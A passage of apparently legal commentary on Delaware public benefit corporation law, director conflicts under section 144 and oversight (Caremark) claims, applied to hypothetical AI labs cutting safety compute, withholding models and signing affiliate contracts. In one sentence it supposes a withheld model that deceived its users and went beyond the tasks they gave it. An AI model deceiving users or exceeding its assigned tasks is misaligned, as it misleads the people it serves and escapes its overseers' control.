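- "the pecuniary interests of the stockholders," which means their money;
- "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct," a group without further definition, which at a frontier lab could include users, employees, workers whose jobs the models take over and, after a bad enough accident, nearly everyone;
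- the "specific public benefit or public benefits" that the charter names.

The statute does not weight or rank the interests a board must balance. The interests of outsiders may also conflict with the mission. If a lab withholds a model that could have helped doctors find treatments, the decision materially affects the patients who must wait for it, yet the lab's charter commits it to safe development. A board can therefore find support in the statute for almost any serious position on a release.

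Under Section 365(b), directors do not owe "any duty to any person" on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct. A person injured by a lab's model therefore cannot sue the directors for breaching their balancing duty, however badly they neglected the mission. Only stockholders who own enough stock can bring that claim.

The same subsection contains the PBC safe harbor. When directors make a balancing decision, the law treats them as having met their duties to the corporation and its stockholders if the decision was "informed and disinterested" and was one that at least some sensible person could approve. The second condition is essentially the test for waste. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) concludes that the safe harbor works as a business judgment rule in statutory form.

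Delaware's legislature amended section 365(c) in directors' favor in 2020. Owning the company's stock no longer by itself gives a director a conflict of interest over balancing, unless it would do so at an ordinary corporation. Without that rule, a plaintiff could have argued that every director with a large holding was biased toward profit, and at a lab worth $500 billion those holdings can be enormous. The subsection also provides that if directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or indemnification, under which the company pays directors' legal costs and sometimes their liabilities. Before 2020 a company had to write this protection into its charter. Now directors have it unless the charter takes it away.

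The law firm Cooley explains that the 2020 amendments also removed the supermajority vote required to become a PBC or stop being one. Stockholders can now end the balancing duty by an ordinary majority vote, unless the charter requires more.

Section 366 adds a requirement that a PBC give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board sets the standards and makes the assessment itself. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

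The report could still be awkward for the example lab. If an earlier statement used the share of computing power spent on safety as a standard, the next one would have to show the drop from 20% to 4%. Section 366 does not forbid the board from choosing a different measure before then, but stockholders could compare the two statements.

### The first decision

For thirteen years directors had no written Delaware ruling on what these duties require. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, gave them one on July 29, 2026, in a dispute over a student lender. (Nathan Cook, like Laster, is a judge on the Court of Chancery.)

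MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, makes loans to international students. Its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money from new investors. Two of its lenders, the investment firms Tilden Park and King Street, held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in new financing, with an option to convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each, later raised to $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. Conversion would raise the two lenders' holding to nearly 85% of the stock.

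The board gave the decision to a special committee of three directors without ties to the lenders. The committee hired its own lawyers and bankers and invited other bidders, giving them nine days to make offers. MPower's outside lawyer and its chief executive recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock wrote to ask for one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a vote. Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the common stock then sued the committee's members, as well as the lenders for helping them.

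A sale of control at an ordinary corporation triggers the *Revlon* doctrine, which comes from a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court case about the takeover of the cosmetics company. Directors must seek the best price reasonably available to stockholders, and the court reviews their efforts with enhanced scrutiny. Cook held that the duty to get the best price cannot apply to PBC directors because the statute requires them to weigh other interests against price. But he reasoned that enhanced scrutiny might still apply, since a sale of control has the same "enormous implications" at any kind of company. Under what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a court could ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He left open whether Delaware law includes such a test.

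This part of the ruling matters to any lab that might receive a takeover bid. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), some practitioners see PBC status as a "sweet pill" that permits or even requires directors to turn down a higher offer from a buyer who would abandon the mission. Cook's reasoning supports the milder version, that directors may turn the offer down. Newmark and Buckmaster feared what eBay would do with craigslist, and they could have argued this much more strongly if craigslist had been a PBC, but the form didn't exist in 2008.

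The plaintiffs' concessions made it easy for Cook to dismiss the case under the safe harbor. They accepted that the committee's members were disinterested and independent, and admitted having no facts that showed gross negligence. They never alleged waste, and that claim would have failed because MPower received cash it badly needed. They alleged that the bankers should have searched harder for a better price, but their complaint didn't address whether the committee had considered students or anyone else the deal might affect. They raised that point only in a later brief, and Cook found it too late and unsupported by facts. He noted that they hadn't demanded MPower's internal records before suing, though they could have.

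Cooley warns boards against reading too much into the result, since MPower never had to show that its directors had balanced anything. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco are more reassuring in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, where they expect significant protection for any PBC board that is informed and disinterested and has a rational purpose. Both readings are sound, but the reassuring one applies to boards that can document their deliberation, and Cooley's warning applies to boards that cannot.

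The safe harbor can also protect third parties. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, it ends claims that a third party helped directors breach their duties, because the law treats the directors as having committed no breach. An exculpation clause does not end those claims, because it removes only the directors' own liability for damages. If a cloud provider pressed a lab's board to launch early, a stockholder who could not defeat the safe harbor would have no claim against the directors for breach or against the provider for assisting them.

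### Whether a judge can enforce a balance

Critics of the PBC form doubt that judges can enforce the balancing duty. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that a benefit corporation can use its public purpose as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that its fiduciary duties would do little to restrain it.

1. Section 365(a) names three interests and gives them no weights.
2. Without weights, a judge has no way to decide that 20% of computing power for safety is a balance and 4% is not.
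3. Even a judge who had a view could not act on it, because section 365(b) protects any informed, disinterested decision short of waste.
4. The people whom the mission protects cannot sue, and most stockholders who can sue care more about profit.
5. A stockholder who proved a failure to balance would normally collect no damages from the directors, because section 365(c) keeps the failure within the exculpation clause unless they had a conflict of interest.
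6. The duty therefore does not constrain what directors do.

This argument is persuasive when a board has considered all the interests and favored one of them, but it fails when the board never considered the public benefit. Suppose the example lab's directors approved the safety cut after a budget presentation in which nobody mentioned safety. They did no balancing at all. A judge could reach that conclusion without knowing how much computing power the lab should devote to safety, just as the court in *Van Gorkom* found the directors uninformed without first working out what Trans Union was worth.

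The statute supports this reply because its safe harbor covers only informed decisions, and Cook read "informed" to mean informed about the interests directors must balance. He also thought a plaintiff might conceivably plead bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance. Section 365(c) would probably still rule out damages, but it applies only to exculpation and indemnification, so a court could in principle order a board to suspend the decision and consider it properly.

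One passage in the opinion could hurt a plaintiff who sues over safety. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must allege a failure to become informed about the three interests, and both Cooley and Sidley read this as requiring a failure on all three. Read literally, the passage would protect directors who studied profits carefully but ignored safety. That would defeat the purpose of section 365(a), and a later judge will more likely hold that ignoring any one interest is enough. Cook did not need to settle the point because the MPower plaintiffs had complained only about money.

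The critics are still largely right about outcomes. Cooley advises boards to record in their minutes that they weighed all three interests, which a board can do in an afternoon. If a judge sends a decision back, the directors can deliberate more carefully and vote the same way. Stockholders can enforce only a duty to consider the mission, which is easy to satisfy, though somebody at the lab will at least have to explain to the directors what work a cut would stop.

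A founder who wants more than this can put a firmer rule in the charter. Laster described several ways to do so in the Meta case, including a narrow statement of the company's purpose and explicit limits on the directors' powers. A clause reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety research would give a judge a number to enforce, but the right number might change within a year. A general promise to develop AI responsibly, like the one in Anthropic's charter, avoids that problem but loses most of the precision.

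### The safety cut under both forms

If the example lab were an ordinary corporation, a challenge to the safety cut would almost certainly fail. Suppose the lab spends $30 billion a year on computing. Lowering the safety share from 20% to 4% frees $4.8 billion of computing a year for products and other research, and that is an ordinary business reason for the cut. A stockholder could argue that the cut will cost more in the long run by making an accident more likely, but the court would treat this as a disagreement about strategy and leave it to the board. The cut is not waste either, because the lab still gets the use of the computers. The earlier public promise does not change the fiduciary analysis much, though breaking it might mislead customers or investors, which would raise claims outside the balancing duty.

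As a PBC, the lab has to justify the cut more fully. Its charter names the safe development of AI, so the cut plainly involves the directors' balancing duty. If the directors heard from the safety team which projects would end, asked what risks that created and decided that the products mattered more, the safe harbor protects them. They could even believe that the cut makes the lab safer overall, for instance because a richer lab can afford more safety research later. A judge would not test that theory unless no sensible person could accept it.

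If the directors considered only revenue, a stockholder could make the argument that MPower's plaintiffs left out of their complaint. The stockholder would need supporting facts, such as minutes and board papers that never mention safety. A court that agreed would probably order the directors to reconsider, without requiring them to pay anything. The lab might then cut the share to 4% again and record its reasons in a memo.

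The executives usually allocate computing power without a board vote, but section 365 gives the balancing duty to the board and the safe harbor to directors, and does not mention officers. A lab's lawyers could argue that officers must help the company meet section 362(a)'s general requirement that a PBC "shall be managed" in a balanced way, and that they deserve matching protection. Cook had no reason to decide this, since the MPower stockholders brought no claim against an officer. Until a court does, an executive who made the cut alone would have to rely on the ordinary business judgment rule, whose application to officers is also unsettled.

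OpenAI made a promise much like the example lab's. In July 2023 it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power.

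No stockholder could have brought a balancing claim over OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety, because OpenAI was not yet a PBC. A nonprofit controlled its business through a company with capped profits. Even under today's structure, a judge would first have to determine what OpenAI had promised. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power secured by mid-2023, for use over four years, and OpenAI's total then grew so fast that the same amount soon became a far smaller share. A company could fully keep such a promise while using only 4% of its total computing power for safety.

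### The withheld model under both forms

The stockholder who objects to the withheld model complains that the lab gave up $10 billion a year. The real loss may be smaller, because models go out of date quickly and a successor may earn the same money within months, but it is still large enough to attract a lawsuit.

Directors of an ordinary corporation would defend withholding a model by arguing that an accident could cost the lab more than the model would earn. If they believed this and had looked into it, the business judgment rule would protect them, and *Shlensky* suggests that a court might even supply a reason they had not given. They would face more legal risk if the minutes recorded that the board thought the model would very probably be profitable even after counting every accident and was withholding it purely to protect strangers, which is close to what Ford said about his cars.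 Even then, it is hard to imagine a judge ordering a company to release a product that its own engineers consider dangerous.

PBC directors can openly record the same reason in the minutes. Section 365(a) lets them accept a loss to stockholders for the sake of the public benefit, and the safe harbor protects the decision if they were informed and disinterested. They must still consider the money, because a board that refused to look at the $10 billion would be ignoring one of the interests the statute names, as would a board that never mentioned safety. Directors who had a revenue forecast in front of them and a genuine safety concern would very probably defeat a lawsuit at the outset.

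If the lab's tests had shown that the withheld model deceived its users and went beyond the tasks they gave it, the corporate form would hardly matter. Customers don't want such a model, so the commercial reason and the safety reason would point the same way, and an ordinary corporation could hold it back as safely as a PBC. (OpenAI's directors would have a further defense in a case like this, since a commitment to the attorneys general requires them to put the mission first on safety questions.)

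The PBC form would matter more for a model that worked well, sold well and mainly endangered people who were not customers. An ordinary board that wanted to hold back such a model because of the danger would have to find a business reason, while a PBC board could cite the danger itself.

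## When conflicts of interest end deference

A judge stops deferring under either the business judgment rule or the PBC safe harbor if too many of the directors had a conflict of interest. The example lab's obvious problem is the affiliate deal, because the chief executive partly owns the firm on the other side of a $30 billion contract. The early release is harder to classify. Nobody paid the chief executive to launch early, but most chief executives own a lot of their company's stock, which an early launch could make more valuable.

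### Interest, independence and fairness

Under the duty of loyalty, a director is "interested" in a decision that brings a personal financial benefit "not equally shared by the stockholders," according to a Delaware Supreme Court test quoted in *Delaware Court of Chancery and Delaware Supreme Court Top 10 Cases* (Manwaring, Carroll and Lagoumis, 2026). The benefit must also be large enough to sway that particular person, so a $50,000 fee might disqualify a retired professor but not a billionaire. A director with no stake can still lack independence because of close ties to someone who has one, such as a sibling or an employer.

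One director's conflict of interest doesn't normally end deference to the board's decision. A court drops the business judgment presumption if the directors without conflicts are not a majority, or if a conflicted director dominated or deceived them. Courts have traditionally also dropped it when a controlling stockholder was on the other side of the deal. The court then reviews the decision for entire fairness, and the defendants usually have the burden of proof.

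The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). The conglomerate Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal used UOP's information to prepare a study, which found that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. Nobody showed the study to UOP's other directors, and Signal paid $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Signal had not dealt fairly with the other stockholders. It told judges to consider both fair price and fair dealing, which covers the timing, the negotiations and what the people approving the deal knew.

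Judges can rarely decide fairness from the written filings, so a conflict often gets a plaintiff to trial, or at least to a settlement. The plaintiff may still lose, as in *Trados*, where the directors had conflicts but proved that their sale was fair. A plaintiff who wins may also recover little. The Court of Chancery canceled Elon Musk's entire 2018 Tesla pay plan after finding that he controlled the company when it granted the plan and that the defendants had not proved the plan fair. Manwaring and colleagues report that the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the plan in December 2025 because cancellation would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The plaintiff had offered no other remedy, and the court awarded $1.

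### What Delaware changed in 2025

Until 2025, section 144 of Delaware's corporation law did little more than keep a contract from being void merely because an interested director had taken part, and it left fiduciary duties to judges, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025). The judges had become strict about controlling stockholders. In a case about Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court (2024) held that a controller who wanted business judgment review needed approval from both an independent committee and the other stockholders, even in deals that did not buy those stockholders out.

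Delaware's legislature responded after companies had begun to leave the state, and Fenwick's *Open for Business* also links its response to the Musk pay ruling. The governor signed S.B. 21 on March 25, 2025. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) rewrote section 144 to give conflicted deals safe harbors.

| Kind of deal | Approval that protects it |
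|---|---|
| With a director or officer, or a firm in which one has an interest | Disinterested directors **or** disinterested stockholders |
| With a controlling stockholder | A disinterested committee with power to reject the deal **or** disinterested stockholders, if the deal depends on their vote |
| A controlling stockholder takes the company private | Both the committee and the stockholders |

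The directors who approve must know the important facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Stockholders must be informed and free from coercion. If the approval meets these conditions, a court cannot award damages or block the deal because of the conflict. If it doesn't, the defendants can still prove that the deal was fair. On December 4, 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge to the $10-a-share buyout of the software company Zuora, which had both kinds of approval, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026).

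S.B. 21 also made directors' independence harder to challenge. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, the court presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which the director isn't a party. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut that presumption. In *Ayers v. Foley*, the first decision to apply it, ordinary business ties, shared board seats and joint minority investments in sports teams were not enough, according to *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

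The amendment soon faced a constitutional challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Clearway Energy had bought an asset from its majority stockholder in April 2024 with a committee's approval but no stockholder vote. The parties did not dispute these facts (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). Under the Match ruling, a court would have reviewed the deal for fairness, but the new law made approval by a proper committee enough to avoid that review. The plaintiff argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies and wrongly applied the law to past deals.

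The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning: the Court of Chancery still hears these cases, the legislature had long limited what it could award in them, for instance through exculpation clauses, and the legislature had said plainly that the new rules applied to earlier deals.

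### What plaintiffs can still attack

*Rutledge* did not decide what counts as a proper approval. In August 2026 *Dodiya v. Franklin* showed how a board can lose the protection. The chief executive of Whole Earth Brands allegedly leaked confidential information to his father's investment firm, which then bid for the company. He refused to promise to stop, and he resigned as chief executive but kept his board seat. The other directors sent him papers from the committee negotiating the sale, but stockholders approved the deal after reading that he had been walled off from it.

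Judge Lori Will found these allegations strong enough to defeat both safe harbors at that stage, because the directors had plausibly been grossly negligent and the stockholders had plausibly voted on false information. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* reports that she nevertheless dismissed the claims against all five outside directors because the charter exculpated them. Only the former chief executive and the executive chairman, who had obtained a $1.4 million consulting contract, remained in the case. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) cites this as evidence that directors are well protected even on egregious facts. That is right for outside directors, but the person with the conflict also lost the safe harbor, and exculpation does not cover disloyalty.

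Good faith is the less settled condition. Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wanted a new share structure that would let them keep control while selling their stake down to as little as 2% of the stock. Laster blocked the plan in October 2026. He found a reasonable chance that the plaintiffs could prove the special committee had acted to appease the founders instead of serving the company, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*.

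The ruling is contentious because Laster also found the committee independent and not negligent. Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*, argues that Laster stripped the safe harbor of its value and departed from the Disney definition of bad faith, which requires a conscious disregard of duty. Part of this criticism goes too far. The statute lists good faith separately from gross negligence, so the legislature must have thought that a careful committee could still fail, as it would if it worked diligently for the wrong person. It is less clear whether Laster had enough evidence of that. He let Cloudflare seek an immediate appeal, and the Delaware Supreme Court had not ruled on it by early December.

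Section 144(d)(6) still allows some legal challenges. A court can stop a deal that violates the company's charter or bylaws, or an agreement with or order of a government authority. That exception could matter at OpenAI, which made commitments to two attorneys general. Stockholders can also sue an outsider who knowingly helped directors breach their duties. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) raises the question of what a court could do for a plaintiff who learns of a deal only after it has closed, and notes that anyone seeking an injunction may have to post an expensive bond.

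### The affiliate deal, step by step

Suppose the chief executive owns 2% of the example lab and 10% of the other firm, which rents out data centers. If the $30 billion contract is overpriced by $5 billion, the chief executive loses $100 million through the lab's stock and gains $500 million through the other firm's. The lab's other stockholders get only the loss. The chief executive's interest is plainly material, even if he or she sincerely believes that the lab needs the computing power.

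The next step is to count how many of the other directors have conflicts. A director whose venture fund owns part of the supplier probably has one, and so does the chief executive's brother or sister. A director whose only tie to the chief executive is having served with them on another board years ago is very likely disinterested under *Ayers* and *Dodiya*. In *Dodiya*, more than $12 million in pay from an earlier job with an interested colleague did not disqualify a director, partly because the job had ended in 2014.

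If five of the nine directors are disinterested, know about the stake and approve the contract carefully, the full board's vote is enough without a committee. If only four are disinterested, the board must give the decision to a committee of at least two disinterested directors or obtain the committee's recommendation. A careful board would probably use a committee in either case, because a judge might later find that one of the five was not disinterested.

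If a conflicted majority simply approves the contract, the defendants have to prove that it was fair. The judge would hear evidence about what similar capacity cost elsewhere and whether the lab sought bids from other suppliers. If the chief executive's own staff wrote the terms and no one sought a second bid, the defendants would struggle to prove fair dealing. They might still show that the price was fair, for instance because chips were scarce and no other firm could deliver that year. If they failed to prove fairness, the natural measure of damages would be the overpayment. Canceling the contract would be difficult after the *Tesla* ruling, since a lab that had used the data centers for two years could not return the computing it had used.

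When Oracle bought the software company NetSuite for $9.3 billion in 2016, Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, owned about 28% of Oracle and an even larger share of NetSuite. He stayed out of the board's discussions, and a special committee "negotiated in hard-nosed fashion" for a lower price, according to the 2023 ruling quoted in A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Concludes Founder and Largest Shareholder Was Not a Controller*. The defendants won, but only after a trial over whether Ellison controlled Oracle.

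Under the new section 144, that dispute would probably end much sooner. A stockholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board counts as a controller only with at least a third of the voting power and the authority of a manager. Ellison held less than a third, as did Musk, who had about 22% of Tesla when it granted his pay plan. The example lab's chief executive holds only 2%.

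The lab could instead ask its stockholders to approve the contract, without counting the chief executive's shares. *Delaware Chancery Dismisses KnowBe4 Take-Private Challenge* (Brauerman, Antonelli and Boos, 2026) describes a May 2026 decision about the $4.6 billion buyout of the security company KnowBe4. The court confirmed that an informed, uncoerced stockholder vote can restore deference when a board has conflicts but no controlling stockholder is involved. A lab may dislike this route because it would have to disclose to stockholders the important terms of a computing contract, which it would rather hide from rivals.

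As a PBC, the lab could also use the safe harbor in section 365(b). Greco and Guarnera note that in the MPower case, Cook said he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim under section 144 if section 365(b) had not already ended it. But the two protections address different complaints. Section 144 bars relief based on the conflict in a director's or officer's deal. A stockholder who complained that the committee never considered how the contract affected safety would be making a balancing claim, which section 144 doesn't clearly cover.

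### Is stock in the lab a conflict?

A chief executive who owns 2% of the example lab has $10 billion in its stock. On the invented numbers used earlier, the early release is worth $1.9 billion on average to all stockholders together, so the chief executive's share is $38 million. That would sway most people, but Delaware law does not treat it as a conflict, because every other stockholder gains in the same proportion. S.B. 21's definition of a material interest excludes benefits that go to "the corporation or the stockholders generally."

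Courts usually find large stockholdings reassuring, because someone with $10 billion in a company has a strong reason to make it more valuable and would lose heavily if a reckless launch ruined it. Even a wish for quick money does not necessarily count as a conflict. In *Manti Holdings v. Carlyle* (2025), minority stockholders claimed that the investment firm Carlyle had rushed the sale of a company because the firm's fund was due to pay out. After a trial, the court found that Carlyle, like the minority stockholders, wanted the highest price, and it deferred to the board.

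This reasoning assumes that directors owe their duties only to stockholders. On the same numbers, the early release costs outsiders $3 billion on average, but none of that loss reduces the value of the chief executive's stock. This does not affect the fiduciary analysis at an ordinary corporation, but directors of a PBC must also balance outsiders' interests. A PBC director with a fortune in the stock resembles an arbitrator who owns shares in one of the parties, so the usual answer does not explain that director's motives.

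Directors who own stock may gain from favoring profit over the public benefit, but under section 365(c), a PBC director's stock ownership generally does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing the two. The opposite rule would have disqualified nearly every founder from every decision with a downside for the public. Anthropic's structure reduces the risk of financial bias by letting trustees with no financial stake choose most of the board, although the directors they choose may own stock.

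Some rewards, such as a cash bonus for launching by a certain date, would create a conflict even under the usual rule. Stock options about to expire could also create one, since their holder may profit from a brief rise in the price and owes nothing if it later collapses. The affiliate deal could also create a conflict in the decision to release early. If the lab pays the supplier according to how much people use its models, each launch earns the chief executive money that other stockholders do not get.

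Even when a decision involves a conflict of interest, a properly informed vote by disinterested directors would normally keep the business judgment rule in place. A lab where officers approve releases has no such vote. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final risk decision, so a launch bonus for either would be a serious legal mistake. But a stockholder who proved the conflict would win only a trial on whether the decision was fair to the corporation and its stockholders, who were better off on average. Courts have not decided whether a public benefit corporation's decisions must also be fair to its mission.

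### Directors on both OpenAI boards

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board. Delaware allows such overlap, but *Weinberger* held that people who sit on two boards owe each company undivided loyalty, and that the difficulty of serving both does not reduce this duty. In *James Wei v. Jesse Levinson*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, stockholders of Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon bought, alleged that certain directors had this kind of conflict.

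The conflict is clearest when the two organizations bargain with each other. For example, the Group might want to issue shares that would dilute the Foundation's stake, or the Foundation might want free computing power for its charitable projects. The same people would then be negotiating for both sides. The Foundation also appears to be a controlling stockholder under section 144, because it can appoint the Group's directors, so either a committee or the other stockholders would have to approve the deal. The committee's members should be Group directors with no seat at the Foundation. S.B. 21 provides that being a controller's nominee is not in itself evidence of a conflict, but owing the controller a fiduciary duty is a much stronger tie.

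A release decision is less clear-cut. The Foundation owes charitable duties, so its directors might want more testing than the Group's investors would choose, and an investor could allege that they delayed a model out of loyalty to the Foundation rather than the Group. The allegation would be fairly weak because the Group has its own public mission, which its directors may weigh against profit, and the Foundation, with its large stake, would also lose money from the delay. Personal gain, the usual sign of disloyalty, would be absent.

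Directors accused of the opposite, rushing a release to enrich investors, would not have a conflict at the Group merely because they shared that benefit with stockholders. A director could therefore be disinterested as a member of the Group's board and still have failed the Foundation.

### Controlling founders, and leaving Delaware

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. That alone doesn't make every decision he influences conflicted, because section 144 applies its controller rules only to deals with the controller or deals that give the controller something other stockholders don't get. If he pressed Meta to release a model early, a Delaware court would ordinarily defer to the board. The court would not ordinarily defer if he had Meta buy computing power from a company he owned, unless a committee or the other stockholders had approved the purchase.

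Plans that entrench a founder are closer cases. Investors have sued to block a new Meta share structure that they say would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock without giving up control, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. The Court of Chancery will hold a hearing in January. In 2022 it upheld an extension of founder control at the advertising company Trade Desk, which both a committee and the stockholders had approved. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Blesses MFW Process and Dismisses Challenge* notes the court's view that directors can honestly think founder control is best. AI founders can make that argument with some force, since they often say their control protects the mission from impatient investors.

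Anthropic may have two controlling stockholders under the new definition: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, through its board seats, and the founders' company, through its general votes. If so, a contract that specially benefited the founders' company would need more than a vote of the full board.

Public investors in xAI own shares in its Texas parent, SpaceX, so Texas law governs their claims against SpaceX's directors even if a Nevada subsidiary released the model. Musk was on both sides of the deal when SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026. At a Delaware company where Musk had the same degree of control, the directors would have needed approval from a qualifying committee or a qualifying stockholder vote, or proof that the deal was fair.

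Texas wrote a strong business judgment rule into its statutes in May 2025. For listed companies, and for others that opt in, a plaintiff must disprove the presumption that directors and officers acted properly and prove a breach that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the corporation's powers. Texas also lets companies bar suits by small stockholders. Nevada has a similar rule for damages, unless the company's charter provides for greater liability. In *Guzman v. Johnson* (2021), Nevada's Supreme Court held that a director's personal interest alone does not shift the burden of proof.

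Directors who honestly approved an overpriced contract because of divided loyalties could owe damages in Delaware. In Texas or Nevada, they would probably owe nothing unless the plaintiff proved something close to deliberate wrongdoing. For a merely careless AI release, the choice of state matters little for directors, because Delaware charters usually shield them from damages anyway, but it matters more for the chief executive, because a Delaware charter cannot provide that protection in derivative suits.

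A controlling founder might therefore want to move, and stockholders have argued that the move itself is a conflict of interest. Gregory Maffei controlled the travel company TripAdvisor, whose board decided to convert it into a Nevada corporation without a special committee or a separate vote of the minority stockholders. In *Palkon v. Maffei* (2024), Laster let a challenge proceed on the theory that the conversion would protect Maffei and the directors from lawsuits, a benefit other stockholders would not share.

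The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) and applied the business judgment rule. It considered the benefit too speculative to count because the plaintiffs had not identified any existing claim that the move would weaken or any deal that would follow it. The result depends on timing. A lab that moved to Nevada when no suit was expected would probably get deference, but probably not if it moved after an accident to weaken an impending suit. The difficult case is a move made while the chief executive has a safety team's written objection to the next release, when no claim exists yet but the directors can already guess what a plaintiff would allege.

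## The duty to monitor safety risks and obey the law

When a board leaves release decisions to its officers, a stockholder who sues the directors has to challenge their failure to act. Delaware law allows this through an oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim. The stockholder alleges that directors or officers failed in bad faith to monitor a central risk, or that they ignored warnings. Stockholders rarely win these claims, but some of their few successes came after people had died.

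### Two forms of one claim

Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Stockholders blamed the directors for not stopping this. Before 1996, Delaware directors could generally trust their employees unless something looked suspicious. In its opinion approving a settlement that year, the Court of Chancery wrote that directors must also try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Aneiros and Woody (2023) note in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect* that the court called the stockholders' theory one of the hardest for a plaintiff to win on.

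The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the claim ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees had not reported suspicious transactions, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. The court described two ways in which directors could be liable, which Compliance Week quotes:

- They "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls.
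- They set up a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations," and so never learned of problems that needed their attention.

Under either form, directors are liable only if they knew that they were not doing their duty. AmSouth's stockholders lost because the directors had a working system that the company's employees had failed to follow.

The court classed the claim as one of loyalty because directors cannot be loyal without a good-faith belief that they are serving the company, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* explains. This makes the claim harder to prove, since even gross negligence is not enough. It also means that exculpation clauses, which would otherwise have ended nearly all these suits at the outset, do not cover the claim. Judges usually have to infer bad faith from other facts, such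 as years of minutes with no mention of the risk.

### Ice cream, a cancer drug and two airplane crashes

In 2015, a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. Managers had been receiving bad test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no process for learning about food safety problems. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim against the directors proceed because food safety was "mission critical" at a company that made only ice cream. Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank who has written about boards and AI, points out that the plaintiff did not have to show that the directors had received a specific warning.

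Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court replied that neither fact showed any effort by the directors to monitor safety. A lab could have the same problem if it had a detailed internal risk policy but its board heard only about revenue and launch dates.

*Clovis* (2019) involved a board that did receive the information. Clovis Oncology had no drug on the market, and its future depended heavily on a treatment for lung cancer. Under the trial's rules, a tumor counted as responding only if a later scan confirmed it. Managers publicized a response rate of around 60% that included unconfirmed responses, while the confirmed rate was around 30%. The board allegedly received reports that made clear the published figure included unconfirmed responses. When the confirmed rate became public in November 2015, the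 share price fell by about 70%. The Court of Chancery let the second form of claim proceed, reasoning that directors who followed the trial so closely could plausibly have recognized the violation and done nothing. A lab's board would be in a similar position if it knew that executives were publishing safety results calculated in a way the lab's own test rules forbade.

The first Boeing case combined both forms. Two 737 MAX airplanes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Meson recounts that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular reports on it and failed to act after the first crash. The claim survived in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, payable to the company. Boeing also agreed to create a board safety committee and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

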